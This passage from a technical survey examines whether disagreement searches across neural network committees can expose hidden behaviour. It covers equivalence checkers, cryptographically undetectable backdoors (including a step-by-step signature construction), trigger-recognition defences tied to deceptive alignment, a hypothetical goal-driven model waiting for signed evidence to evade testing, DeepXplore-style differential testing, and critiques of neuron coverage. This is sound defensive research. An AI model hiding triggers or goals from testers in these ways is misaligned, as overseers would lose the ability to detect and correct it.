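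The 2021 paper's own tool, NNEquiv, does not need the two networks to have similar weights. It passes a set of inputs through one network, splits the set wherever a ReLU unit could be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and passes the pieces through the other network. NNEquiv found a difference within two minutes in 890 of 900 test regions, compared with 315 for the best version of a rival tool. However, Teuber and colleagues had centred each region on a point where random sampling had already shown the networks to differ, so the test gives little evidence of how well NNEquiv finds differences that sampling would miss.

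Bounds on numerical differences are of little use for proving that two networks choose the same top class, because near a boundary between classes even a small difference can change the answer. VeryDiff therefore checks for agreement only where the original network gives its top class a probability of at least δ. The score of that class then exceeds every other class's score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If VeryDiff can prove that each of these leads differs by less than this amount in the second network, both networks must choose the same class.

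Even with this allowance, the tool found inputs that changed the class in 1,427 of 1,600 questions about the particle-jet networks, which nobody had tampered with. Separately trained members also differ on many ordinary inputs, so a tool that stops at the first difference will usually return one of those.

### A backdoor that no efficient search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how to alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. They use a digital signature scheme, which signs messages with a secret key and lets anyone check the signatures with a public key. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

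The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a secret key and a public key.
2. Treat every input to the classifier as a message followed by a possible signature. In a loan application, the least significant digits of the amount requested could carry part of the signature.
3. Add a circuit that uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the message. ReLU networks and similar models can implement any such circuit.
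4. If the check fails, output the original classifier's answer. If it succeeds, output whatever the attacker wants.

The attacker can trigger the backdoor on any input by signing its message part and writing the signature into the rest, and the change can be small. An ordinary input has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature by accident, so the altered classifier is as accurate as the original.

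Any input on which the two models differ contains a valid signature, so a method that found one without the secret key could forge signatures. With a scheme of the usual 128-bit strength, the best known forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. The security proof depends only on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

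Suppose the altered model replaces the original in a committee, and an efficient search queries the members. The first query on which the altered model answered differently from the original would be a forgery, so the search almost certainly never makes such a query and returns the same disagreements as it would with the original model, whatever disagreement score it uses.

Access to the weights does not make a differing input easier to find either, since the checking circuit contains only the public key. But an investigator with the weights may well discover that a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the circuit, and they acknowledge that someone who examines the model might recognise it. The investigator could then reject the model without ever having seen it misbehave.

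Examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor do not help anyone construct new ones, because old signatures do not help anyone forge another. With the linear rules that Diakonikolas and colleagues studied, by contrast, a few examples of the rare answer made the rest much easier to find. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

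### Backdoors hidden in the weights

The signature construction hides the triggered inputs but may not hide the backdoor itself. For much narrower classes of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also give *white-box* results, in which a tester with the full weights and training data still cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor.

One class is random Fourier features, a network with a single hidden layer of cosines. Its first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the cosines. The attacker runs the training honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the class. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for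 quantum computers. A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version. The trigger is the same addition every time, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can work out the key. The result does not imply that harmful inputs are hard to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the Fourier version, an efficient procedure without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The tester still cannot tell from the model, or from the result of any efficient search on it, whether someone planted a backdoor.

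Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box hiding to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs to a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The measure of hiding is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two procedures give to any event. The distance between honest and backdoored training, measured over complete models including every weight, is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This limits every possible test, even one with unlimited computing power. But the bound falls slowly as compression increases. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, compressing n = 10,000 inputs to m = 100 gives a bound of 0.1, so the theorem would still allow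 a test that is 10 percentage points more likely to raise an alarm on a backdoored model than on an honest one. Reducing that difference to one point would take a compression of 10,000 to 1.

The key to this backdoor is a vector z such that, for any input x, the model maps x and x + z to unusually close outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues describe x and x + z as distant inputs with close outputs, although the formal definition requires only that the two inputs differ. In one demonstration, they altered a picture of an ankle boot so that the network placed the altered picture closer to the original than to another random picture of a boot. An attacker with the key can therefore pass off one input as another, for example to make a system miss something it should have flagged. The key does not let the attacker choose any output for a given input, as the signature backdoor does, or turn a slight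 change of input into a large change of output.

Without the key, finding a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those of x and x + z is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). The other models in a committee would have different random first layers and would probably not give x and x + z such similar outputs. Comparing the models' outputs on the pair would reveal the backdoor, but a search would first have to find the pair.

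Large language models do not meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that uses program obfuscation to cover some language models, but the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. It may be enough to recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game, and they chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender who must judge a model without being given a particular input can fail. This is the formal game behind ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment. It proceeds as follows:

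1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

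The defender sees the whole function as well as the input. The order of the steps matters because it removes the symmetry described earlier, which would leave the defender guessing. Suppose the attacker knew the trigger x* before choosing f, and every function in the class returned yes on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that returns yes at x* and an f* that returns yes somewhere else instead. The defender would then see a function that returns no at x*, as an unmodified function does on almost every input.

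If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is:

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, as in the bounds for query by committee, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defence is the majority vote described earlier, which predicts the function's answer on the suspect input from samples of its other answers. Each sample must be large compared with d, so that the prediction is reliable, but not large compared with 1/ε, so that it probably contains none of the inputs on which f and f* differ. Both conditions can hold when d·ε is small. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a billion, the defender's chance of losing is on the order of one in a million.

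The defender can therefore recognise a rarer trigger more reliably, because the rest of the function is better evidence of what the answer should have been, even though a search needs more queries to find it. This benefit disappears when the function class is too flexible. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is typically at least about as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, a trigger of one in a billion is too common for the theorem to guarantee anything better than a guess.

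Limited computing power changes the result again. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The second proof uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. It also uses a type of pseudorandom function whose key can be altered to hide the function's value at one chosen input. Together, these let the attacker change the answer at the trigger without leaving any sign that an efficient defender could detect, even if the defender has the trigger and the full program.

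Recognition can also be much easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time, follows a branch after each check, and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

A short calculation shows why one evaluation can be enough. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in f*. The two trees then disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is one in a billion, a + b must be at least 30. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 3% of random inputs to depth 15 or deeper, so a is probably below 15, and b must then be above 15. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches depth 15, and will be wrong at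 most about 3% of the time, whether the tree is f or f*. This test uses only the depth the input reaches, so the defender doesn't need to predict what the tree's answer should have been.

No search could find a signed input that triggers the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, but if an attacker submits one to a whole committee, the altered member will disagree with the others and the odd-one-out score will rise. Running the committee on every real request could therefore catch a trigger that testing beforehand would have missed. This requires running every member each time, and ordinary disagreement will cause many false alarms. It also fails if the other members share the backdoor, or if the attacker can send the input to the altered member alone.

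Goldwasser and colleagues suggest another defence that requires neither finding nor recognising the trigger. It averages the model's output over many slightly altered copies of each input, so that any trigger smaller than the alterations has little effect. The average stays accurate only if the right answer changes smoothly with the input. The defender also needs a limit on the size of the trigger, and an attacker who knows how large the alterations will be can design a trigger that still works.

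### Whether the argument needs an attacker

One objection is that someone deliberately hid all these backdoors. In the signature construction, the attacker generates a key and builds a circuit to check it. Ordinary training has no obvious way to produce such a circuit, because gradient descent improves a model in small steps and an almost correct signature check is useless. A goal that arose in training would more plausibly respond to features the model already uses, such as a date later than its training data or signs that its actions have real effects. Testers can imitate many of these features, and the model might react weakly even to a partial imitation, which would help guide a search.

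This reply is a strong objection to treating the signature result as a prediction about hidden goals. It is weaker when a committee includes models from outside suppliers, the case Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind. A buyer who cannot rule out a malicious supplier cannot treat a search that finds no disagreements as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues also suggests that inputs can be impossible to find even when nobody has hidden them. It implies that every model meeting its three conditions, even an honestly trained one, has pairs of inputs that have nearly equal outputs but that no efficient algorithm can find. The difficulty comes from the random first layer, which engineers might use for ordinary reasons. The attacker only arranges to know one of these pairs. Still, the pairs are accidental collisions, and they do not show that training could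 attach a goal to an input that is equally hard to find.

A capable goal-driven member might not need a planted key either, because it would only have to recognise its trigger, while a tester would have to produce it. Some evidence is easy to check but very hard to fake, such as a new message signed with an established organisation's key. A member that acted only after checking such a message would be as hard to expose by search as the model with the planted circuit. This case is hypothetical, and it requires a model that can carry out the check and has a reason to wait for such strong evidence. The member would also miss every opportunity that came with weaker evidence.

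The reply therefore removes one reason to expect a search to fail, but it doesn't show that a search would work. That would require a proof that when training produces a hidden goal, the inputs that activate it are either common enough to find by sampling or raise the disagreement score over a wide enough area to guide a search. None of these papers proves anything like this for networks trained by gradient descent.

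## Gradient search on classifiers: DeepXplore and its successors

The proofs don't establish whether differences between trained networks are widespread enough for a search to follow. Experiments on image, driving and malware classifiers partly answer this. Gradient search can usually find inputs on which separately trained models disagree, often in under a second, but most of the differences it finds are ordinary weaknesses that every model has.

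The method comes from *differential testing*, a software-testing technique in which a tester gives the same input to several programs written independently for the same task and compares their outputs. McKeeman described the approach in 1998 and applied it to C compilers. A tester who generates a random C program may not know what it should print, but if one compiler's version prints a different number from the rest, at least one compiler has probably made a mistake. In 2014, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues used artificial certificates, called frankencerts, to test the libraries that check website certificates. A library that accepts a certificate the others reject may let an attacker impersonate a website.

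### How DeepXplore works

Jana was also one of the four researchers who brought the method to neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used an advantage that networks have over compilers. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so a program with access to the weights can calculate which small change will push two networks apart. DeepXplore works as follows:

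1. Take a *seed*, an unlabelled input that every model assigns to the same class c.
2. Pick one model j at random to be the one that departs.
3. Calculate the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input.
4. Adjust the gradient so that it makes only permitted changes.
5. Move the input a step of size s in that direction.
6. If model j now gives a different class from the others, save the input and go to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

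The objective has three terms:

obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c. The first term rises as the other models give the agreed class a higher probability, and the second rises as model j gives it a lower one. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on changing model j's prediction relative to preserving the other models' predictions. In the third term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no saved input has yet activated, and λ₂ sets the weight on activating it.

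The third term serves *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs has activated. For a set T, a threshold t and a network with N neurons:

Coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with f_n(x) > t for at least one x in T) / N

The paper's formula requires the output to exceed t on every input, but in the experiments, one input is enough. A full run of DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until the saved inputs reach a chosen level of coverage.

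A pair of tiny classifiers shows the steps at work. Each takes two numbers and answers yes with a probability given by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Model A uses z = 2x₁ + x₂ and model B uses z = x₁ + 2x₂. They have no hidden neurons, so the coverage term drops out. Let B be the one to depart, with λ₁ = 1 and s = 4. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), which gives the gradient:

Gradient = p_A(1 − p_A) · (2, 1) − p_B(1 − p_B) · (1, 2)

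At the seed (0.5, 0.5), both models assign probability 0.82 to yes, and the gradient is (0.149, −0.149). After one step, the gradient is (−0.010, −0.313).

| | x₁ | x₂ | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| After step 1 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| After step 2 | 1.06 | −1.35 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The first step raises A's confidence and lowers B's. The second lowers both, but B's falls much faster, and the models now disagree. The search would have been slower from a seed on which both models were nearly certain. At a probability of 0.9999, the slope is 0.0001 instead of 0.149, so the same step size would hardly move the input. Disagreements are even harder to find when a model responds only to one exact trigger, because its output may have no slope towards the trigger.

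### Permitted changes

Without limits, the search could turn a photograph into noise. Pei and colleagues therefore restricted the changes separately for each kind of data:

- **Lighting:** every pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same amount, and the average of the gradient decides which.
- **One obstruction:** only the pixels inside a small rectangle change, as if something blocked part of the lens.
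- **Dirt:** several tiny patches may become darker but not lighter.
- **Android apps:** the search may add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but may not remove entries or touch the code.
- **PDF files:** each feature changes only within limits taken from earlier research on evading PDF malware detectors.

These rules also help identify which model is wrong. Slightly darkening an image of a road should not change which way a car should steer, and adding a manifest entry does not make a malicious app harmless. If the models agreed on the right answer for the seed, that answer is probably still right, so the model that changed its answer is probably wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a driving network correctly turned left on one image, but turned right into a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

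The constraints can also hide differences. The lighting rule would have kept the search on the line x₁ = x₂, where the two small classifiers above always give identical probabilities, so it would never have found a disagreement, although one lies two ordinary steps away.

### A search for the odd one out

DeepXplore's objective works much like an odd-one-out score, because it increases when one model departs while the rest keep their answer. For the two inputs compared earlier, with the third member departing and λ₁ = 1, the first two terms total 1.70 when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10, and 1.51 when they are 0.98, 0.55 and 0.02. Like the odd-one-out score, the objective is higher for the input with a lone dissenter, though by a smaller margin.

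DeepXplore chooses one model in advance and then searches for an input on which that model disagrees with the others. If the search succeeds whichever model is chosen, as it did in the published experiments, success doesn't show whether the chosen model is unusual. An investigator looking for a goal-driven model would have to compare the models, for example by how many steps the search takes to make each one disagree, or by what kinds of input make it do so.

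### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen models, three for each of five datasets. The three models for a dataset differed in architecture or configuration. They counted the differences found for each model using 2,000 seeds from the test data. In separate runs, they measured how long it took to find the first difference on a laptop with a graphics card. The times below cover all the settings they tried.

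| Dataset | Task | Differences found for each of the three models | Seconds to the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.17–0.65 |
| ImageNet | objects in photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06–9.3 |
| Udacity driving | steering angle | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | malicious PDFs | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Drebin | malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 5.8–7.65 |

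According to the DeepXplore abstract, finding an error-inducing input took a second or less on average for all the models. The first difference took longer to find on ImageNet and Drebin, however. Pei and colleagues note that the first difference for a seed is much harder to find than later ones.

The paper compares DeepXplore with random test inputs and adversarial examples by neuron coverage, which was on average 34.4% higher than with random inputs and 33.2% higher than with adversarial examples. It does not compare them by the number of disagreements found, which matters more for a disagreement search. A rough comparison is possible for MNIST, where the three models had error rates of 1.67%, 1.41% and 1.04% on the test images. The models can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, which is at most 4.1% of the total. A tester could therefore expect at most about 82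 disagreements from 2,000 unmodified images. DeepXplore found ten times as many even for the digit model on which it found the fewest.

These counts are weaker evidence about searching a large space of inputs than they seem. In every image experiment except the one that produced the paper's sample pictures, DeepXplore used only the lighting rule. An ImageNet photograph has many thousands of pixel values, but under this rule the search could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, so a simple scan through brightness levels might have found many of the same differences. The malware experiments are better evidence that gradients help, because in those the search had to choose among many features.

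Pei and colleagues also used the inputs to improve the models. They labelled 100 inputs by majority vote, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and trained three classifiers for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. Majority labels are less reliable when the models all learn from the same data.

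Another experiment comes closer to the search for a deviant member. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of the same digit classifier, one on clean data and one on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They used DeepXplore to create images that the clean model called 9 and the polluted model called 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images, but Pei and colleagues do not report how many correctly labelled images they flagged by mistake. The fault was also large, affecting roughly 1,800 images, since nines make up about a tenth of the data. The testers knew which model was faulty and which two digits to search between.

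### How similar the models can be

DeepXplore works only when the models differ enough for gradient search to find an input on which they disagree. To measure how much difference is enough, Pei and colleagues trained a small digit classifier, LeNet-1, for ten epochs, then made variants by changing the number of training images, filters per convolutional layer, or training epochs. For each variant, they counted the steps DeepXplore took to find a first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds, and stopped the search if it reached 1,000 steps.

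| Change from the original | Steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | none within 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 1,000 training images | 504 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |
| 5 epochs | 454 |
| 40 epochs | 210 |

The search failed only when the models were identical or their training sets differed by one image out of 60,000. The search changed only brightness, so its failure does not show that the two models agreed on every nearby image.

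When the committee members were trained separately, DeepXplore will usually stop at an ordinary weakness close to the seed before it reaches a rare trigger. Nearly identical members have fewer ordinary differences, so any disagreement between them deserves more attention, but the search takes longer and may find nothing.

### Dropping the second model

Finding several models for the same task can be difficult. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one, because it compares a model's answer on an image with its answer on a slightly altered copy. If the change is too small to see, the right answer should stay the same, so two different answers mean that at least one is wrong. The objective is the sum of the scores of the classes ranked just below the model's first choice, minus the score of the first choice, plus the outputs of neurons targeted for activation. By default it uses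 four of these lower-ranked classes and ten neurons. DLFuzz also keeps altered images that increase coverage and mutates them again.

On the same MNIST and ImageNet networks as DeepXplore, with 20 seed images for each, DLFuzz produced 339% more error-inducing images on average, with changes about 90% smaller. It also took 20% less time per image on average, although it was 59% slower on ResNet50, the largest network. DLFuzz's count is higher partly because it can save several versions of the same seed image, while DeepXplore moves on after its first success with a seed. For the smallest digit network, DLFuzz produced 47 images and DeepXplore produced 20, the most it could produce in one pass over 20 seeds. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 of their images and found none in which the object had changed.

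DLFuzz is useful for finding adversarial examples, but it tests a single model instead of searching for disagreements within a committee. If the model gives the same wrong answer on an image and on everything close to it, DLFuzz finds no inconsistency, whereas comparing it with a second model might reveal the error at once. A goal-driven committee member that responds to the subject of an image instead of its fine detail would pass DLFuzz's test.

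### Comparing a model with its compressed copy

Developers often already have a second version of a model, because they compress large networks to run on phones and other small devices. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, and *pruning* removes weights or whole units. Developers need to know where compression has changed the model's answers, which the compressed model's overall accuracy may not show.

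*TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a digit classifier with 32-bit weights to its 16-bit copy. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 MNIST test images, so they probably disagree on no more than about 3 in 10,000 such images. Yet a guided search that mutated test images found disagreements starting from 70% of the images it tried, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.4. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, such changes can be easy to see. Random mutation found no new disagreements with the same number of attempts, so the guidance accounts for the search's success here.

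Later programs improved the search without using gradients. *DeepEvolution* (2019) chose test images with methods that evolve a population of candidates. In two comparisons of quantised networks, one of these methods, cuckoo search, found 71 and 136 disagreements, while TensorFuzz found 8 and 17 with the same number of test images.

DiffChaser also evolves its inputs and needs only the models' outputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) compared it with a newer program, DFLARE, on thirteen pruned versions of an image classifier. DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed, while DiffChaser found one from 86.3%. For one compressed model and 500 seeds, DiffChaser took 6.1 hours in total and used roughly 4,700 queries per seed. DFLARE took 8.9 minutes in total and used about 147 queries per seed. On quantised models for hyperspectral images,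 which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, *DiverGet* (2022) also found more disagreements than DiffChaser, although it did not always find the first one sooner.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most of these disagreements occur near the boundaries between classes. It also found some that it calls extreme disagreements, in which the original model's margin exceeded 0.95. There were 226 of these on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 9 on a set of wildlife images, 3 on MNIST and none on a set of film reviews. All of them came from one 8-bit quantisation tool.

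Someone looking for hidden behaviour would naturally examine the confident disagreements first, since sorting by confidence would remove most of the borderline cases. But the CIFAR-10 result shows that rounding errors can produce hundreds of confident disagreements without any hidden goal. A compressed copy is also a poor reference, because it will usually inherit any hidden goal the original has, and both models will then depart from the intended behaviour on the same inputs instead of disagreeing.

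The exception is a backdoor that appears only after compression. The paper on the *ReQOR* defence (2026) reports that language models with such backdoors differ more internally from their quantised copies than clean models do from theirs, even on harmless prompts. That comparison used clean versions of the same models, which a defender would not have.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) applies the comparison to everyday errors. It tests whether disagreement between a small model and its quantised copy reveals when the model is wrong, using three scores: whether the top answer changes, how much probability the copy assigns to answers other than the original's top answer, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two models is the same as mean KL apart from the base of the logarithm. The paper also includes a control that other disagreement searches could use. It replaces the rounding errors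 with random noise of the same average size, to separate the effect of quantisation from the effect of disturbing the weights at all.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

DeepXplore introduced a disagreement objective and neuron coverage. Neuron coverage, which had more influence on software researchers, is based on *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Tests cannot find an error in a line they never run. Code coverage is almost uninformative for neural networks, because ten random inputs ran every line of code for all the models Pei and colleagues tested but activated at most 34% of their neurons.

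Pei and colleagues also tested the coverage term by comparing λ₂ = 1 with λ₂ = 0 in three MNIST runs of 2,000 seeds each. With the term on, coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776. They considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and its seed, and in these runs only the brightness could change. A greater distance therefore meant a larger change in brightness and was not evidence that the search had found more kinds of error.

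Critics soon questioned whether coverage measured thoroughness. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons of a network, and reports that some errors were still undiscovered after coverage had reached 100%. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools succeeded because they searched for adversarial examples rather than because they used coverage. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible internal states into small regions and count how many the tests reach. According to the paper, adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while natural inputs are sparse, so a program that searches for adversarial examples will find errors wherever it looks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019)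 reports a similar finding.

The most extensive test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer, which raises coverage. With different models, settings and target layers, this gave them 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They then checked how coverage correlated with three properties that a good test suite should have, with 64 correlations for each:

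- **Finding errors:** coverage had a strong positive correlation with the success of the attacks in 2 cases and a negative one in 33.
- **Natural images:** the corresponding figures were 1 and 44.
- **Balanced outputs:** coverage went strongly with an even spread of predicted classes in 3 cases and had a negative correlation in 21.

As the weight on the coverage term increased, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. The MNIST results explain the unbalanced outputs. Images of the digit 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to make every image look more like an 8 to the network. In a test that started with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as 8s.

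Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a correlation as support only if it was at least 0.7, which is a high standard. On one of the larger image classifiers, coverage had moderate positive correlations with attack success, of 0.5 to 0.6 in most settings, but the averages across models were close to zero or negative. They also examined test inputs made with DeepXplore's own code. No correlation there was strong enough to support any of the three claims, and many of the driving scenes had become completely white. They warned against making coverage the goal of a search, though they did not call it useless. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that tests built to raise coverage found fewer defects than tests built by following gradients.

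Supporters of coverage have partly defended it and tried to improve it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) argues that measures based on a network's internal structure complement other measures of a test suite and still have practical uses. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the activation threshold and measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together.

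Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, reply that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so a larger test suite appears to cover less. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Work on coverage continues, and a long survey of the field, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, appeared in 2025.

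The criticism undermines the third term of DeepXplore's objective and its rule for ending a run. A search that reaches full coverage without finding a suspicious disagreement is little evidence that none exists. The criticism does not affect the first two terms. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured errors in single models under attack, not disagreements between models, and DeepXplore's results show that its search finds more disagreements when λ₂ is zero.

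Coverage was meant to stop a search from returning many variants of the same disagreement, but that problem remains unsolved. Newer programs try to measure variety in the inputs themselves. ARGUS, described in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), blends images inside a generative model instead of changing pixels directly. It aims to produce inputs that are realistic, varied and likely to cause errors.

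The number of errors these programs find is not enough to show which is best. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compared several and found that DeepFault succeeded in 1% of attempts on simple images and 90% on CIFAR-10. SinVAD succeeded in 100% of attempts in one test, but some of its images were entirely black.

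## Keeping the inputs realistic and letting people judge

A search program that can alter an image's pixels freely can usually make two networks disagree, even when both are sound. Most of the images it finds are adversarial examples, so the disagreements are weak evidence that either network is flawed. Researchers have tried to find more informative disagreements by searching only among real photographs, asking people to judge the results, and constructing images with a generative model.

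### Why an unrestricted search returns adversarial examples

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, ran into this problem while training classifiers to rely on different features. Their method trains a second classifier to match the first on the training data and contradict it on other inputs, so it needs a supply of other inputs. One way to get them is to search for them directly. For an input x and two classifiers that answer 0 or 1, the search looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that minimises:

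−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the classifiers' probabilities on the altered input x + δ. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that they would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. This chance is 0.04 when both give answer 1 a probability of 0.98, and 0.82 when one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1.

The search worked on a toy problem where either a vertical line or a more complex boundary could separate two classes of points in a plane. Pagliardini and colleagues found that it did not work for deep networks on complex inputs. Those networks are so sensitive to small changes that the search could nearly always produce a disagreement, whatever features the classifiers used. For images, they instead used existing pictures from outside the training data.

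Small changes to an input can separate two models' scores more when the input has more values, as a linear example shows. Suppose the weights of two linear classifiers differ by 1/√n on each of n input values, which keeps the distance between their weights the same for every n. A search that can change each value by 0.01 can push their scores apart by up to 0.01 · √n. That is 0.014 for two values and 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If the scores are log-odds, a gap of 3.9 could move two classifiers that both start at a probability of 0.5 to 0.87 and 0.13.

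Rules such as DeepXplore's lighting constraint reduce this problem, but they also exclude most of the inputs where a trigger might be.

### How many generated images people recognise

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge test images made by five programs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, SinVAD and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus alters an outline drawing of a digit. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to look for errors in one model instead of disagreements between several.

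Each program had to produce images that a classifier got wrong, starting from the digit 5 or from a pizza. Each made 100 images of handwritten digits, 100 of house numbers and, except for DeepJanus, 20 in the style of ImageNet. Two of the 220 assessors looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it showed nothing relevant to the task. An image was valid if both assessors chose a class.

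The table shows the published results converted to percentages of all generated images. The first percentage is for images that both assessors recognised as valid, and the second is for valid images that still showed the original class.

| Program | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 / 69 | 52 / 41 | 90 / 85 |
| DLFuzz | 99 / 98 | 70 / 35 | 100 / 95 |
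| SinVAD | 96 / 56 | 67 / 6 | 30 / 25 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 / 50 | 61 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 96 / 89 | 46 / 4 | not tested |

SinVAD made many convincing house numbers, but few of them were still fives. A test of a single model would count these images as errors even when the model had classified the new digit correctly. This matters less in a disagreement search, which does not need the original label. If one model classifies a house number as 1 and another classifies it as 5, a person can look at the image and decide what it shows. The image still has to be recognisable, though, and DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost completely white or black.

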